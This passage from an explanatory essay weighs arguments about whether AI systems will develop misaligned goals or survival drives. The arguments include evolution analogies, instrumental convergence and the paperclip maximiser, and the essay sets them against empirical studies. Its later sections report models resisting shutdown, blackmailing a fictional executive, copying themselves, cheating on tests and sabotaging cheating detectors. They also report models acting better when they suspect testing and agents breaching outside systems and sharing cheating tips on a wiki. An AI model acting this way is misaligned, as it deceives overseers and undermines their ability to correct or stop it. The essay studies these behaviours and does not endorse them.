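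If that happened, developers who had tested their safety methods on weak systems would know little about the strong one that followed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people must therefore get the aims of a superintelligence right on the first try. In *More Was Possible*, a review of their book, Clara Collier objects that this argument requires a sudden jump in ability, which the book hardly mentions and never defends. Yudkowsky replied that his argument does not depend on a jump. He has a point, because even slow progress could eventually reach a stage where mistakes are irreversible. But if progress is slow, the first systems too dangerous to test will closely resemble the ones just before them, which people could test safely.

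Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, also expect a long middle stage. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. AI systems with that much power would show developers what goes wrong while there was still time to fix it. (The three run Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer.)

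### Culture and lost learning

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued that the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks. His essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest.

He begins with an ordinary animal species. Each animal learns throughout its life, and its brain changes billions of times. When it dies, almost everything it learned disappears. Its offspring inherit its genes, which natural selection alters only slightly in each generation, and they have to learn everything again. Humans got around this by teaching others part of what they had learned, so each generation could start where the last one stopped.

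Pope estimates how much difference this made. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. On these assumptions, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one. Even if people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

The calculation treats one change in a brain as equal to one round of natural selection, an assumption nobody can check. It also ignores how much learning is repetition. Every child learns to walk, for example, without adding to human knowledge. But the margin is large enough to allow for both problems. If people passed on only one millionth of what they learn, culture would still be about 1,000 times as fast as genes.

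On this account, our ancestors' brains improved gradually, and the leap came when culture ended an enormous waste of learning. Pope argues that AI companies have no comparable waste to remove, because they put most of their computing into one large training run and keep the parameters it produces. To imitate evolution, a company would have to train millions of tiny networks, delete each one, and keep only a small change to their common design.

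Researchers have tried training on two levels, but with a much smaller imbalance between them than in evolution. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computing for its inner level as for its outer one, and other researchers later got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner level. When OpenAI developed GPT-4, it predicted some of the model's performance from networks trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing. Pope doubts that the preparatory work used as much computing in total as the final run.

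Companies usually train a new model from scratch, but this wastes little because each leading model uses much more computation than the one before. If each used four times as much, all the earlier models together would have used only a third as much as the newest, so reusing their training could not produce a leap like the one humans made.

Pope concludes that forecasters should not use evolution as evidence about AI at all. He imagines engineers who worry that their cars will explode because another company's cars did. They find that "insane space clowns" ran that company and used landmines as hubcaps. They can learn almost nothing from this except not to hire the clowns. His example relies on the same requirement as Hesse's account of analogy, that the cause at work in the source must also be at work in the target.

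He still thinks AI could progress very fast by other routes. AI systems could take over AI research or gather their own training data, for example by running rapid cycles of biology experiments. He expects either route to produce a smaller jump than culture did, and thinks developers could study both in advance.

Pope also expects methods for shaping a model's aims to keep working. He lists eight such methods and eleven recent advances in AI ability, and predicts that none of the methods would fail badly when combined with any of the advances, though some combinations would need ordinary engineering fixes. He is more worried about AI systems that choose their own training data, because a model's aims come largely from its data.

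### Whether the human leap is evidence

Zvi objects that Pope's two routes look a lot like culture. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, he compares AI systems that improve AI training to people who work out how to teach, and AI systems that seek out useful data to parents who prepare lessons for their children. He sees no reason to doubt that many fast copies of a human-level researcher would speed up progress by orders of magnitude.

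The speed-up has been much smaller so far. METR estimates that it is less than a doubling at Anthropic. This fits Pope's expectation of a milder jump, but it doesn't show what would happen once AI systems did all of the research.

Zvi also rejects the claim that evolution provides no evidence about AI. He argues that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people had consciously devoted themselves to spreading their genes, we would have found that reassuring, so we should find our actual history worrying.

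Pope replied with Bayes' theorem, the rule for how much an observation should change a belief. Let G be the hypothesis that something general about learning processes causes sudden leaps. Then

odds on G after seeing the human leap = odds on G before × P(leap | G) / P(leap | not G)

Soares's argument works only if the last probability is close to zero, meaning that the leap would be surprising unless G were true. Pope thinks it is close to one, because culture would have produced the leap anyway. If so, the two probabilities cancel, and the odds on G stay the same.

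This works only if Pope is certain of his explanation. Suppose someone is 80 percent confident in it and thinks that, if it is wrong, the leap had only a 10 percent chance of happening without G. P(leap | not G) is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.82. If this person initially thought G was 20 percent likely, the human leap should raise that to 23 percent. Someone only 50 percent confident in Pope's explanation should go from 20 to 31 percent. Zvi is right that the human case is evidence, but its strength depends on how well we understand the origin of culture.

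Jan Kulveit, another AI risk researcher, thinks we poorly understand the role of culture in human evolution. Many animals pass on more than their genes. Young monkeys imitate their parents, beavers leave dams behind, and mothers pass hormones and microbes to their offspring. If handing down learning was so valuable and evolution had found so many ways to do it, it is odd that only one species advanced so rapidly.

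Kulveit suggests that our ancestors may have lacked something else, such as fire, language or a new way of cooperating. He compares it to a magic spell that gives great power to whoever first says a few words. An ancestor could have been good at learning from others and still not have made such a discovery. The discovery would have sudden effects, and nobody knows enough to rule out an equivalent in AI.

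Pope answered that the other channels already carry as much as they can. A young beaver inherits a dam but not better and better engineering, so the dam gives each generation the same advantage, while human culture keeps growing. He accepted that the leap may also have needed other conditions, such as living on land. His argument requires only that the leap depended on learning having been wasted before, because then AI could not make the same kind of leap without a similar waste to remove.

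This answer preserves most of Pope's conclusion but doesn't explain the timing. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago and has lived without farms for about 96 percent of the time since. If those early people could already teach their children, as seems likely, something else held them back. Population size, climate and chance discoveries are candidates, and researchers disagree about how much each mattered.

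### Learning that AI systems throw away

In the discussion of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who compares brains with AI, suggested another possible source of a jump in abilities. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody gave them new data. The language models of 2023 could not improve themselves like this. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could do so in board games, and it passed the best human players within days by playing against itself. Byrnes expected that someone would eventually build a general system that could do this, and thought its abilities might then rise sharply.

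Pope replied that a system can teach itself only where it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. The rules of chess settle who won, and a computer can check a formal proof, but no quick test shows which of two scientific theories is better. Pope's argument has held up well. Since 2024, developers have trained reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, and these models have made much of their most impressive progress in mathematics and programming.

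Another participant thought the leap might come from understanding rather than from culture. Once a learner understands enough to choose what to study and to notice mistakes, each thing it learns makes the next easier to learn. An AI that reached this threshold would already have access to much of the Internet, and could suddenly make far better use of it. This is compatible with Pope's account of culture. But a person's experience of getting better at studying is weak evidence for a threshold in machines, and nobody has said how to recognise one before an AI crosses it.

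Reasoning models also led to a new defence of the evolutionary comparison. Such a model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, and the developer may reward only the final answer. One of Pope's readers asked whether this had restored the two levels, with training as the slow outer process and the written reasoning as a fast inner one. Natural selection similarly acts on how many offspring an animal has, without correcting what the animal learns during its life.

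Another reader pointed out two differences. Developers can read a model's reasoning and adjust the model in response, which natural selection cannot do with an animal's thoughts. A reasoning model also begins each problem with what it has learned from human writing, while a newborn animal begins with little more than instincts. The first difference would shrink if models began to reason in a form people could not read.

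AI companies do waste some learning, because what a model works out during a conversation is usually lost afterwards. In October 2025 OpenAI said that developers were running about 6 billion tokens, or fragments of words, through its models every minute. At that rate, they would use about 3,000 trillion tokens in a year, about 200 times as many as Meta used to train its large model Llama 3.1. A system that could learn from all of this might improve considerably. But most conversations cover things that models already know, and a factor of 200 is far smaller than the factor of a billion in Pope's calculation.

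### Ice cream, squirrels and contraception

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains why natural selection produced creatures with the wrong aims. A squirrel hides nuts, which helps it survive the winter, but it probably doesn't know that this is why it hides them. Several studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover 70 percent or more of the nuts they hide. A squirrel that planned everything around having descendants would do better, but it would need to understand winter, food and mating. Squirrels had to survive long before they could have evolved such a brain, and an urge to hide nuts was enough.

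The human taste for sugar has a similar origin. Genes could link a sweet taste to pleasure much more easily than they could give our ancestors a concept of nutrition. Sweetness was a good proxy for nutrition because it was easy to detect and sweet foods were usually nutritious. Once people learned to make foods like ice cream, sweetness was no longer a reliable sign of nutrition. Contraception similarly let people have sex without reproducing.

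Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to produce proxies too, because it strengthens whatever improves a model's score, whether or not the developer intended it. The training data may also fit several aims equally well. A model that wants to help people and one that wants people to say it helped will behave alike in most training examples, but differ later when a user would rather hear something false.

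Some critics deny that evolution failed. There are about 8 billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, so human desires have served human genes very well. This is true so far, but in more than half of all countries women now have too few children to keep the population constant. If people had wanted above all to pass on their genes, they would have had more children as they grew richer.

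In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argued that natural selection could not act against a taste for ice cream because no ice cream existed while our ancestors were evolving. But AI developers can penalise unwanted behaviour when they see it. They can also train a model on descriptions of what people value, whereas our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness.

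Pope also denies that modern people resemble an AI that worked well in training and then misbehaved in use. Brains learn throughout life, he argues, so someone born today is a new system trained on different data from their ancestors', and it is no surprise that they behave differently. Zvi was not much reassured, since AI companies will also keep training new systems on new data. Pope was baffled by this objection, because a model's aims have to come from its data and training, and developers choose both.

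Pope is right that developers can respond much faster than natural selection. But they can penalise only the behaviour they see, and nobody could have seen people choose ice cream before people were clever enough to invent it. A superintelligence would probably invent many options that its developers had not thought to test. How well training on the tested options would prepare it for the others depends on how training generalises, and we can't learn that from human evolution.

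*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes that developers may have more in common with animal breeders than with natural selection. Breeders have a purpose, watch the results and change their methods. They wanted dogs that got on with people, and they largely succeeded, though they also produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe. The analogy fits the developer's role better, but it makes the job look easier than it is, because breeders started with wolves, which already lived in groups, and no breed of dog became cleverer than its breeders.

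### A small genome and billions of parameters

Barnett and colleagues make a more technical objection. Natural selection can change a brain only through the genome, which holds far less information than the brain and nothing that the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour. They compare evolution to designing a training method, and gradient descent to training a network. A network's habits are hard to predict from the purpose of its training method alone, and much easier to predict from the network's own goal and data.

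The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 take up 810 billion bytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times the size of the uncompressed human genome.

Barnett and colleagues therefore think that a child's upbringing is a closer comparison than evolution, because a child's learning also changes the connections that determine behaviour. If everyone around a child thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, the child will almost certainly grow up to think so too. They conclude that people do get what they train for.

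Their example of medieval Christians learning that charging interest was a sin is less reassuring than they intended, because many merchants and bankers charged it anyway under other names. Upbringing shaped what these lenders said was right more reliably than what they did. Children have also evolved to need affection and approval, which helps such lessons work. Pope himself considers a person's learning only slightly informative about AI, though much more informative than evolution.

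Yudkowsky and Soares accept the technical difference and draw the opposite conclusion. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the supplement, they argue that the small genome helped to make people kind. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and genes for real friendship were a simpler way to achieve this than a complete guide to lying, which would not fit into a few genes. On their account, gradient descent can fit an enormous number of separate conversational patterns into a model, so the model can learn to sound friendly in each without caring about anyone, just as it can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

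Yudkowsky and Soares also offer a "wild guess" that the models of 2024 are mostly huge collections of fairly shallow patterns, with some deeper thinking. Llama 3.1, for example, has 126 layers with about four successive steps in each, so it performs at most about 500 steps in a row for each token. Reasoning models can take many more steps by building on their own writing, and Yudkowsky and Soares found the models of 2025 less shallow.

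Both sides therefore agree that gradient descent controls behaviour much more finely than natural selection does. They disagree about whether this also brings more control over the aims behind the behaviour. The argument about friendship is a guess about why people evolved to be kind, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves warn that biologists have no complete theory of this. It also weakens their original analogy, because if natural selection and gradient descent differ too much for us to learn much about AI from evolution's success with friendship, we should not learn much from its failure with ice cream either.

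### Experiments on real training

Researchers can avoid the dispute about evolution by training networks and seeing what they learn. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers later moved it, the network often ran past it to the right-hand end. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the network to learn a proxy like this. But when the coin was moved in even a small share of the training levels, the network ran past it much less often, which fits Pope's view.

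OpenAI had similar trouble with a commercial product, GPT-4o. It updated the model in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubtful ideas. The company said it had started rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings from users, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The example closely matches the confusion between helping people and pleasing them. OpenAI noticed the problem quickly, though, partly because users can easily see flattery.

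Training can change a model's behavior far more than anyone intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code. In about 20 percent of its answers, the model gave malicious advice or expressed views such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. In an extended version, published in *Nature* in January 2026, some models gave such answers up to half the time.

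Betley and colleagues also ran a version in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but the trained model did not become malicious. So what the model learned depended on what the behaviour implied about the assistant's character. Natural selection has no obvious counterpart to this, but human behaviour has similar implications. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software is probably dishonest in other ways, whereas showing students a security flaw does not suggest that a teacher is dishonest.

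Researchers at OpenAI found a likely mechanism in 2025. Inside models that had turned malicious in this way, they identified a pattern of activity that was also strong when the model processed the words of morally dubious characters. Training had apparently made the model act like a type of character it had already learned from text. Further training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely reversed the change.

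Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases of real AI misbehaviour, including cheating on programming tasks, extreme flattery and antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok, as evidence of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things. Collier similarly thinks the motives behind AI misbehaviour have been easy to understand, as one would expect from systems trained on human writing.

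Human-like aims would make a model's behaviour easier to predict, but not necessarily safe. One reader of the Mechanize essay said that a person who became superintelligent might also be a disaster, because people's aims conflict and are often selfish. Barnett and colleagues agree that human-like aims are not always harmless, but stress that most people and chatbots rarely behave that badly.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat during realistic training also behaved worse in tests unrelated to the training tasks. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues had given the model documents describing ways to fake success on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where these tricks worked. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

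The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated just as much, but the wider bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. The instruction seems to have worked like the rules of a card game, where a child who bluffs does not usually become a liar because everyone knows that bluffing is allowed. The remedy was simple, but the researchers could use it only because they already knew that the model could cheat.

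## Survival drives, paperclips and tests of real models

Most stories about machines taking over assume that the machines want to survive and to be in charge. People want these things largely because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. AI systems did not evolve this way, so some critics think the stories depend on a false analogy between machines and organisms.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made this objection in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), writing that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal and does not supply the goal itself. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, he compares the fear of a takeover to a fear that jet planes will swoop down and seize our cattle because they have surpassed eagles at flying.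 The geneticist Preston Estep also objected to giving machines the drives of organisms, in the journal *AI & Society* in 2025.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. They cite orangutans and Asian elephants as examples of intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. These animals are good evidence that intelligence need not bring a desire to rule, but they do not show that it can exist without a desire to survive, since an orangutan that does not seek dominance still flees from a tiger.

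Machines could also acquire such drives by evolving. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computers, those best at surviving would spread. *The Selfish Machine* takes this danger seriously but likens today's developers to animal breeders.

### The chess robot and the coffee robot

The usual reply to Pinker and LeCun is that a machine could resist shutdown without any survival instinct. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist, because it can't play chess when it is switched off. He thought it would also try to improve itself, protect its goal from changes, and acquire space, energy and matter. These are instrumental goals, which an agent seeks because they help with almost any other aim.

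Omohundro supported this with a theorem from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for each trip and gaining nothing. The theorem implies that an agent can avoid all such traps only by acting as if it maximised the expected value of a single quantity. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to remove its own inconsistencies until it behaved this way.

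The theorem does not specify the quantity, though, so a machine whose highest goal is to obey its off switch is also consistent. In the paper the talk was based on, Omohundro (2008) limited the claim to robots built "without special precautions".

Bostrom (2012) added in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent has a reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future and its presence would help achieve that goal. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, and more reason to make sure that some system with its goals continues to exist. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", because people can have good reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling a drive to do it.

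In 2019 Russell defended the argument against LeCun and Zador in a public exchange, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Success is worth 1, and with probability p a person will switch the robot off first. If the robot ignores this danger, its expected value is 1 − p. If it can press a button that disables the person, without penalty, its expected value is 1. Pressing the button is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a goal of survival.

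LeCun and Zador accepted the arithmetic but rejected the set-up. Suppose pressing the button lowers the robot's payoff by c, either because its designers penalise harm or because other people would retaliate. The robot then presses it only if p is greater than c. Since p cannot exceed 1, any penalty above 1 keeps the person safe. LeCun thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out such a term, and compared leaving it out to building a car without brakes. He added that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to stay on.

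Russell answered that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objectives. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, had mentioned that the company stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as an admission that it had chosen the wrong objective, while LeCun took it as evidence that people can correct one. Both were right, but Facebook could correct its system because the system did nothing to prevent the change.

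Russell preferred to make machines uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot has a plan that is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to its owner. If the robot goes ahead regardless, the expected value is 0. If it lets an owner who knows the plan's value switch it off when the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.5. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch, although that reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain about the plan's value or the owner makes more mistakes.

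Some critics think even the instrumental argument treats machines too much like organisms. HumanProgress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* argues that properly designed AI systems have conditional goals that people control from outside. This is compatible with Omohundro's claim about careless designs, and the remaining disagreement is over how hard it is to design a system properly.

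Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects on more technical grounds that a chess program searches through positions on a board, and its goal has no meaning anywhere else. The off switch is not part of any board position, so more computing power would never lead the program to stop someone from using it. This is right about chess programs, and Omohundro's example works only if his robot also has a model of the room it stands in. But developers now give AI agents general use of a computer, and an agent may be able to affect the programs that could stop it.

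### What the paperclip maximiser can show

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) gave the best-known example of a machine with inhuman aims, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change this goal, and would turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom was arguing that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A few lines earlier, he had described an equally possible superintelligence whose only goal is to serve humanity.

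The paperclip disaster was meant as an illustration, not a prediction. According to LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, the example is useful because nobody is likely to build a machine that maximizes paperclips, and because paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, arouse little emotion.

The thought experiment relies on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The disaster also requires that somebody builds the machine, on purpose or by accident, that its goal has no upper limit, that it has no other goal that would protect people, and that it is powerful enough to overcome opposition.

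Pinker accepts more of Bostrom's argument than he seems to realise. His remark that being smart is not the same as wanting something is close to the orthogonality thesis. Pinker uses this idea to argue that a superintelligence need not want power, while Bostrom uses it to argue that one need not want to be kind. In a passage reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker calls a machine that turned people into paperclips "artificially stupid". But such a machine could know exactly what people want and still not care, so it would not be stupid in Bostrom's sense. Pinker makes a better point when he doubts that an advanced society would ever invent such a machine and put it in charge.

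A thought experiment cannot settle that, because it gives no probabilities. One could try to estimate them by counting. If a machine could end up in any of 100 situations, one of which is being switched off, and each is equally likely to be the one it wants most, there is a 99 percent chance that it would rather stay on. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general theorems of this sort. But the 99 percent comes from treating all goals as equally likely, and developers do not pick goals at random, just as programmers regularly write useful programs even though almost all possible programs are useless.

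Ceglowski rejects the orthogonality thesis. In his Idle Words talk, he argues that complex minds are likely to have complex motives, and that this may be part of what intelligence is. He expects a real paperclip maximiser to spend its time writing poems about paperclips or arguing about them online. He also describes his roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who lay around smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*.

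The roommate is a fair counterexample to the claim that every intelligent being is ambitious. But people have many competing desires because evolution gave them hunger, fatigue, affection and boredom, and nobody has shown that intelligence requires such a mixture. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) treats messy human motives as one of four possible weaknesses in the framework. He thinks the objections justify caution about the framework's predictions but do not refute it.

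Complex motives would not make a machine safe either. A machine with twenty different goals could still find electricity useful for most of them. AI companies are also unlikely to keep a model that behaves like Ceglowski's roommate, because customers pay for models that do work.

Language models have nevertheless turned out closer to Ceglowski's description of AI than to Bostrom's. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* points out that the classic arguments predate these models, which learn by imitating human text and behave in ways the arguments did not lead people to expect. A model trained on such varied text has no obvious single goal.

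### Parables and predictions

Much of Yudkowsky and Soares's book also consists of thought experiments, and Barnett and colleagues complain that these replace evidence. Nearly every chapter opens with a parable or is a story, and a third of the book follows a fictional AI called Sable. The chapter on why an AI would develop the wrong aims includes about 800 words of conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but almost no research on real models.

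Barnett and colleagues think a theory about current training methods should predict something about current models, though they do not ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence. They call such a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what superintelligences will do.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model's friendly words are weak evidence of its aims, because companies trained it to say them. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office of plotting to poison everyone, which nobody should do without specific evidence. The comparison is too easy on AI, because we know from long experience that coworkers rarely poison each other, and we have no such experience with superintelligences. But Yudkowsky and Soares do cite bad behaviour as evidence of a model's aims, and if good behaviour is weak evidence, bad behaviour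 should be too.

One reader of the essay replied that a logical argument about the future does not need an experiment. This is true of the step from premises to conclusion, and no experiment could refute the reasoning in Russell's coffee robot example. But the forecast of disaster depends on the premise that training produces systems like that robot, and only evidence can show whether it does.

The same reader argued that some failures will appear only in very capable systems. A model that cannot plan a deception will not deceive anyone, so its honesty is weak evidence that its successors will be honest. But if the theory predicts harmless behaviour now and disaster later, harmless behaviour now cannot support it, and its defenders need another reason for their confidence. The reader also complained that when researchers demonstrate a failure, critics dismiss the set-up as artificial. Critics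 who ask for evidence should therefore explain what they would accept.

Barnett and colleagues describe AI misbehaviour as human rather than alien. This description has a similar problem, because people have done almost every bad thing imaginable, so nearly any misbehaviour would fit it.

More specific observations could help decide between the two sides. If a model interferes with its own shutdown, there are at least three possible explanations, and each implies that different changes should affect whether the model does this.

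| Explanation | What should stop the resistance | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| The model stays on to finish its task | Taking away the task | New stories about AI in its training text |
| It misjudges which instruction comes first | Stating that shutdown comes first | A warning that shutdown is permanent |
| It imitates threatened characters from its training text | Training it on different text | A replacement with the same goals |

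Trends are also evidence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, resistance should return as models get better at planning, or persist in less noticeable forms, even after developers train against it. If Barnett and colleagues are right, corrections should carry over to situations not covered in training, and models should behave equally well when there are signs that nobody is watching.

### Models facing replacement

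Several groups have tested what models do when someone is about to shut them down or replace them. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find messages saying it would soon be replaced. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2 percent of the tests.

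Anthropic got far higher rates in 2025 when it put models in charge of email at a fictional company. The models learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and stressed that they had not seen such behaviour in real use.

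An earlier version of the test is more informative about motives. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said that its replacement would share its values and be more capable. It behaved more like a frightened character in a thriller than like an agent that wanted to survive only for the sake of its goals, which should have welcomed a better successor with the same values.

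Critics think such scenarios encourage the behaviour that testers then report. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that stories about AI's will to survive reveal more about us than about language models. It begins with the historian Yuval Noah Harari telling television viewers that GPT-4, unable to solve a CAPTCHA, turned to a website where it could hire a person. In fact, human testers had suggested the website and used it for the model.

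Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran a simpler, less dramatic test in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. They gave 13 models easy problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down. Over more than 100,000 trials, they counted how often a model interfered with the shutdown so that it could finish. Some models did so up to 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to, but behavior varied widely between models. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers normally use to control them.

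Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote during this test. The model seemed to treat solving the problems as its main goal and the shutdown as an obstacle. When the instructions made it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. This fits the second explanation in the table.

Confusion about instructions does not explain every model's resistance. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, an earlier report on the same experiments, the firmest instruction gave allowing shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance generally fell but did not end, and Grok 4's rate rose from 93 to 97 percent, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Models also resisted more when told they would never run again, which should not matter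 to a model that was merely confused about its instructions. Even so, the researchers who designed the test largely agree with Google DeepMind that the models were trying to finish the task rather than acting on a general wish to survive.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for bias without staging a shutdown. A model has to recommend either keeping an existing AI system or replacing it with a new one. It plays each system once, with the same performance figures both times. An impartial adviser would make the same recommendation in both roles. The researchers count how often a model instead recommends the system it is playing in both roles. Biased models made up drawbacks of switching when they played the existing system and dismissed the same drawbacks when they played the new one. People who represent one side in a negotiation do this too, so the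 test may partly measure how readily a model plays the part it is given.

Text can also teach a model to argue for its own survival. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on examples in which an assistant objected to being shut down because it would lose unfinished work and its knowledge of its users. In another version, the assistant recommended against the shutdown, citing the practical losses but expressing no personal stake. The examples with the most explicit first-person reasons had the strongest effect on the models' behavior in new situations. One model, acting as a university help-desk assistant, argued clearly for its own continuation but did not refuse or deceive anyone.

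This result suggests how Pinker could be right about where survival drives come from and still be wrong to find it reassuring. Natural selection made people want to live, people expressed that desire in their writing, and developers trained models on that writing. Anthropic has blamed its models' blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to survive.

Anthropic also reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in its test. This is the kind of correction that Barnett and colleagues expected. But newer models often recognise that they are being tested. In the 2025 experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. A perfect score may therefore mean that a model behaves better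 or that it is better at recognising this test.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They asked whether each study measured what it was supposed to, covered the whole ability in question, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last question. The reviewers rated the evidence for self-preservation only "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. Their sample probably favoured striking results, since they chose studies partly for their influence.

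Better tests may not fix this. Uuk and colleagues note that researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous abilities realistically without acting irresponsibly. They also stress that weak evidence from these models does not refute the theoretical argument, which is about more capable ones.

### OpenAI's incidents

In 2026 OpenAI's agents caused harm outside the company that nobody had asked for. Foretellix CTO Blog's *V&V takes on OpenAI’s long-horizon incidents* discusses two reports that OpenAI published in July. In one, a model designed to work for long periods misbehaved during internal use. In the other, models being tested for hacking ability broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) adds that the cloud company Modal was also affected,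 but no agents left OpenAI's own network.

OpenAI and two independent firms published technical reports on the Hugging Face attack in August. However, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

The agents' aim was clearer in another incident. OpenAI's agents made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki starting in mid-May, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Fortune (2026) reports that they used the wiki as a message board to share tips on cheating at the tasks OpenAI used to evaluate them. OpenAI called this misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions.

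Cheating is common elsewhere too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the objection about contrived scenarios does not apply. METR judged more than 100 task solutions to be cheating. It also collected 24 incidents from public documents and believed that most of them had happened in real use. Of the 24 incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models.

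The wiki incident resembles the paperclip story on a very small scale. The agents took over somebody else's website because it was useful for getting good scores. This required neither hatred of its owners nor an instinct for survival. Bostrom's general point that a system can do harm in pursuit of a trivial aim no longer depends on a thought experiment. Zador and LeCun's prediction that machines will not resist people, because machines did not evolve, has also failed, since some models interfere with shutdown.

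The rest of the paperclip story remains unproven. Nobody has reported a model that pursues one unlimited aim through all its work, or one that people could not stop. The evidence also cannot be used to calculate how likely such a model is. Most of the misbehaviour was tied to a particular task, and a clearer instruction sometimes ended it.

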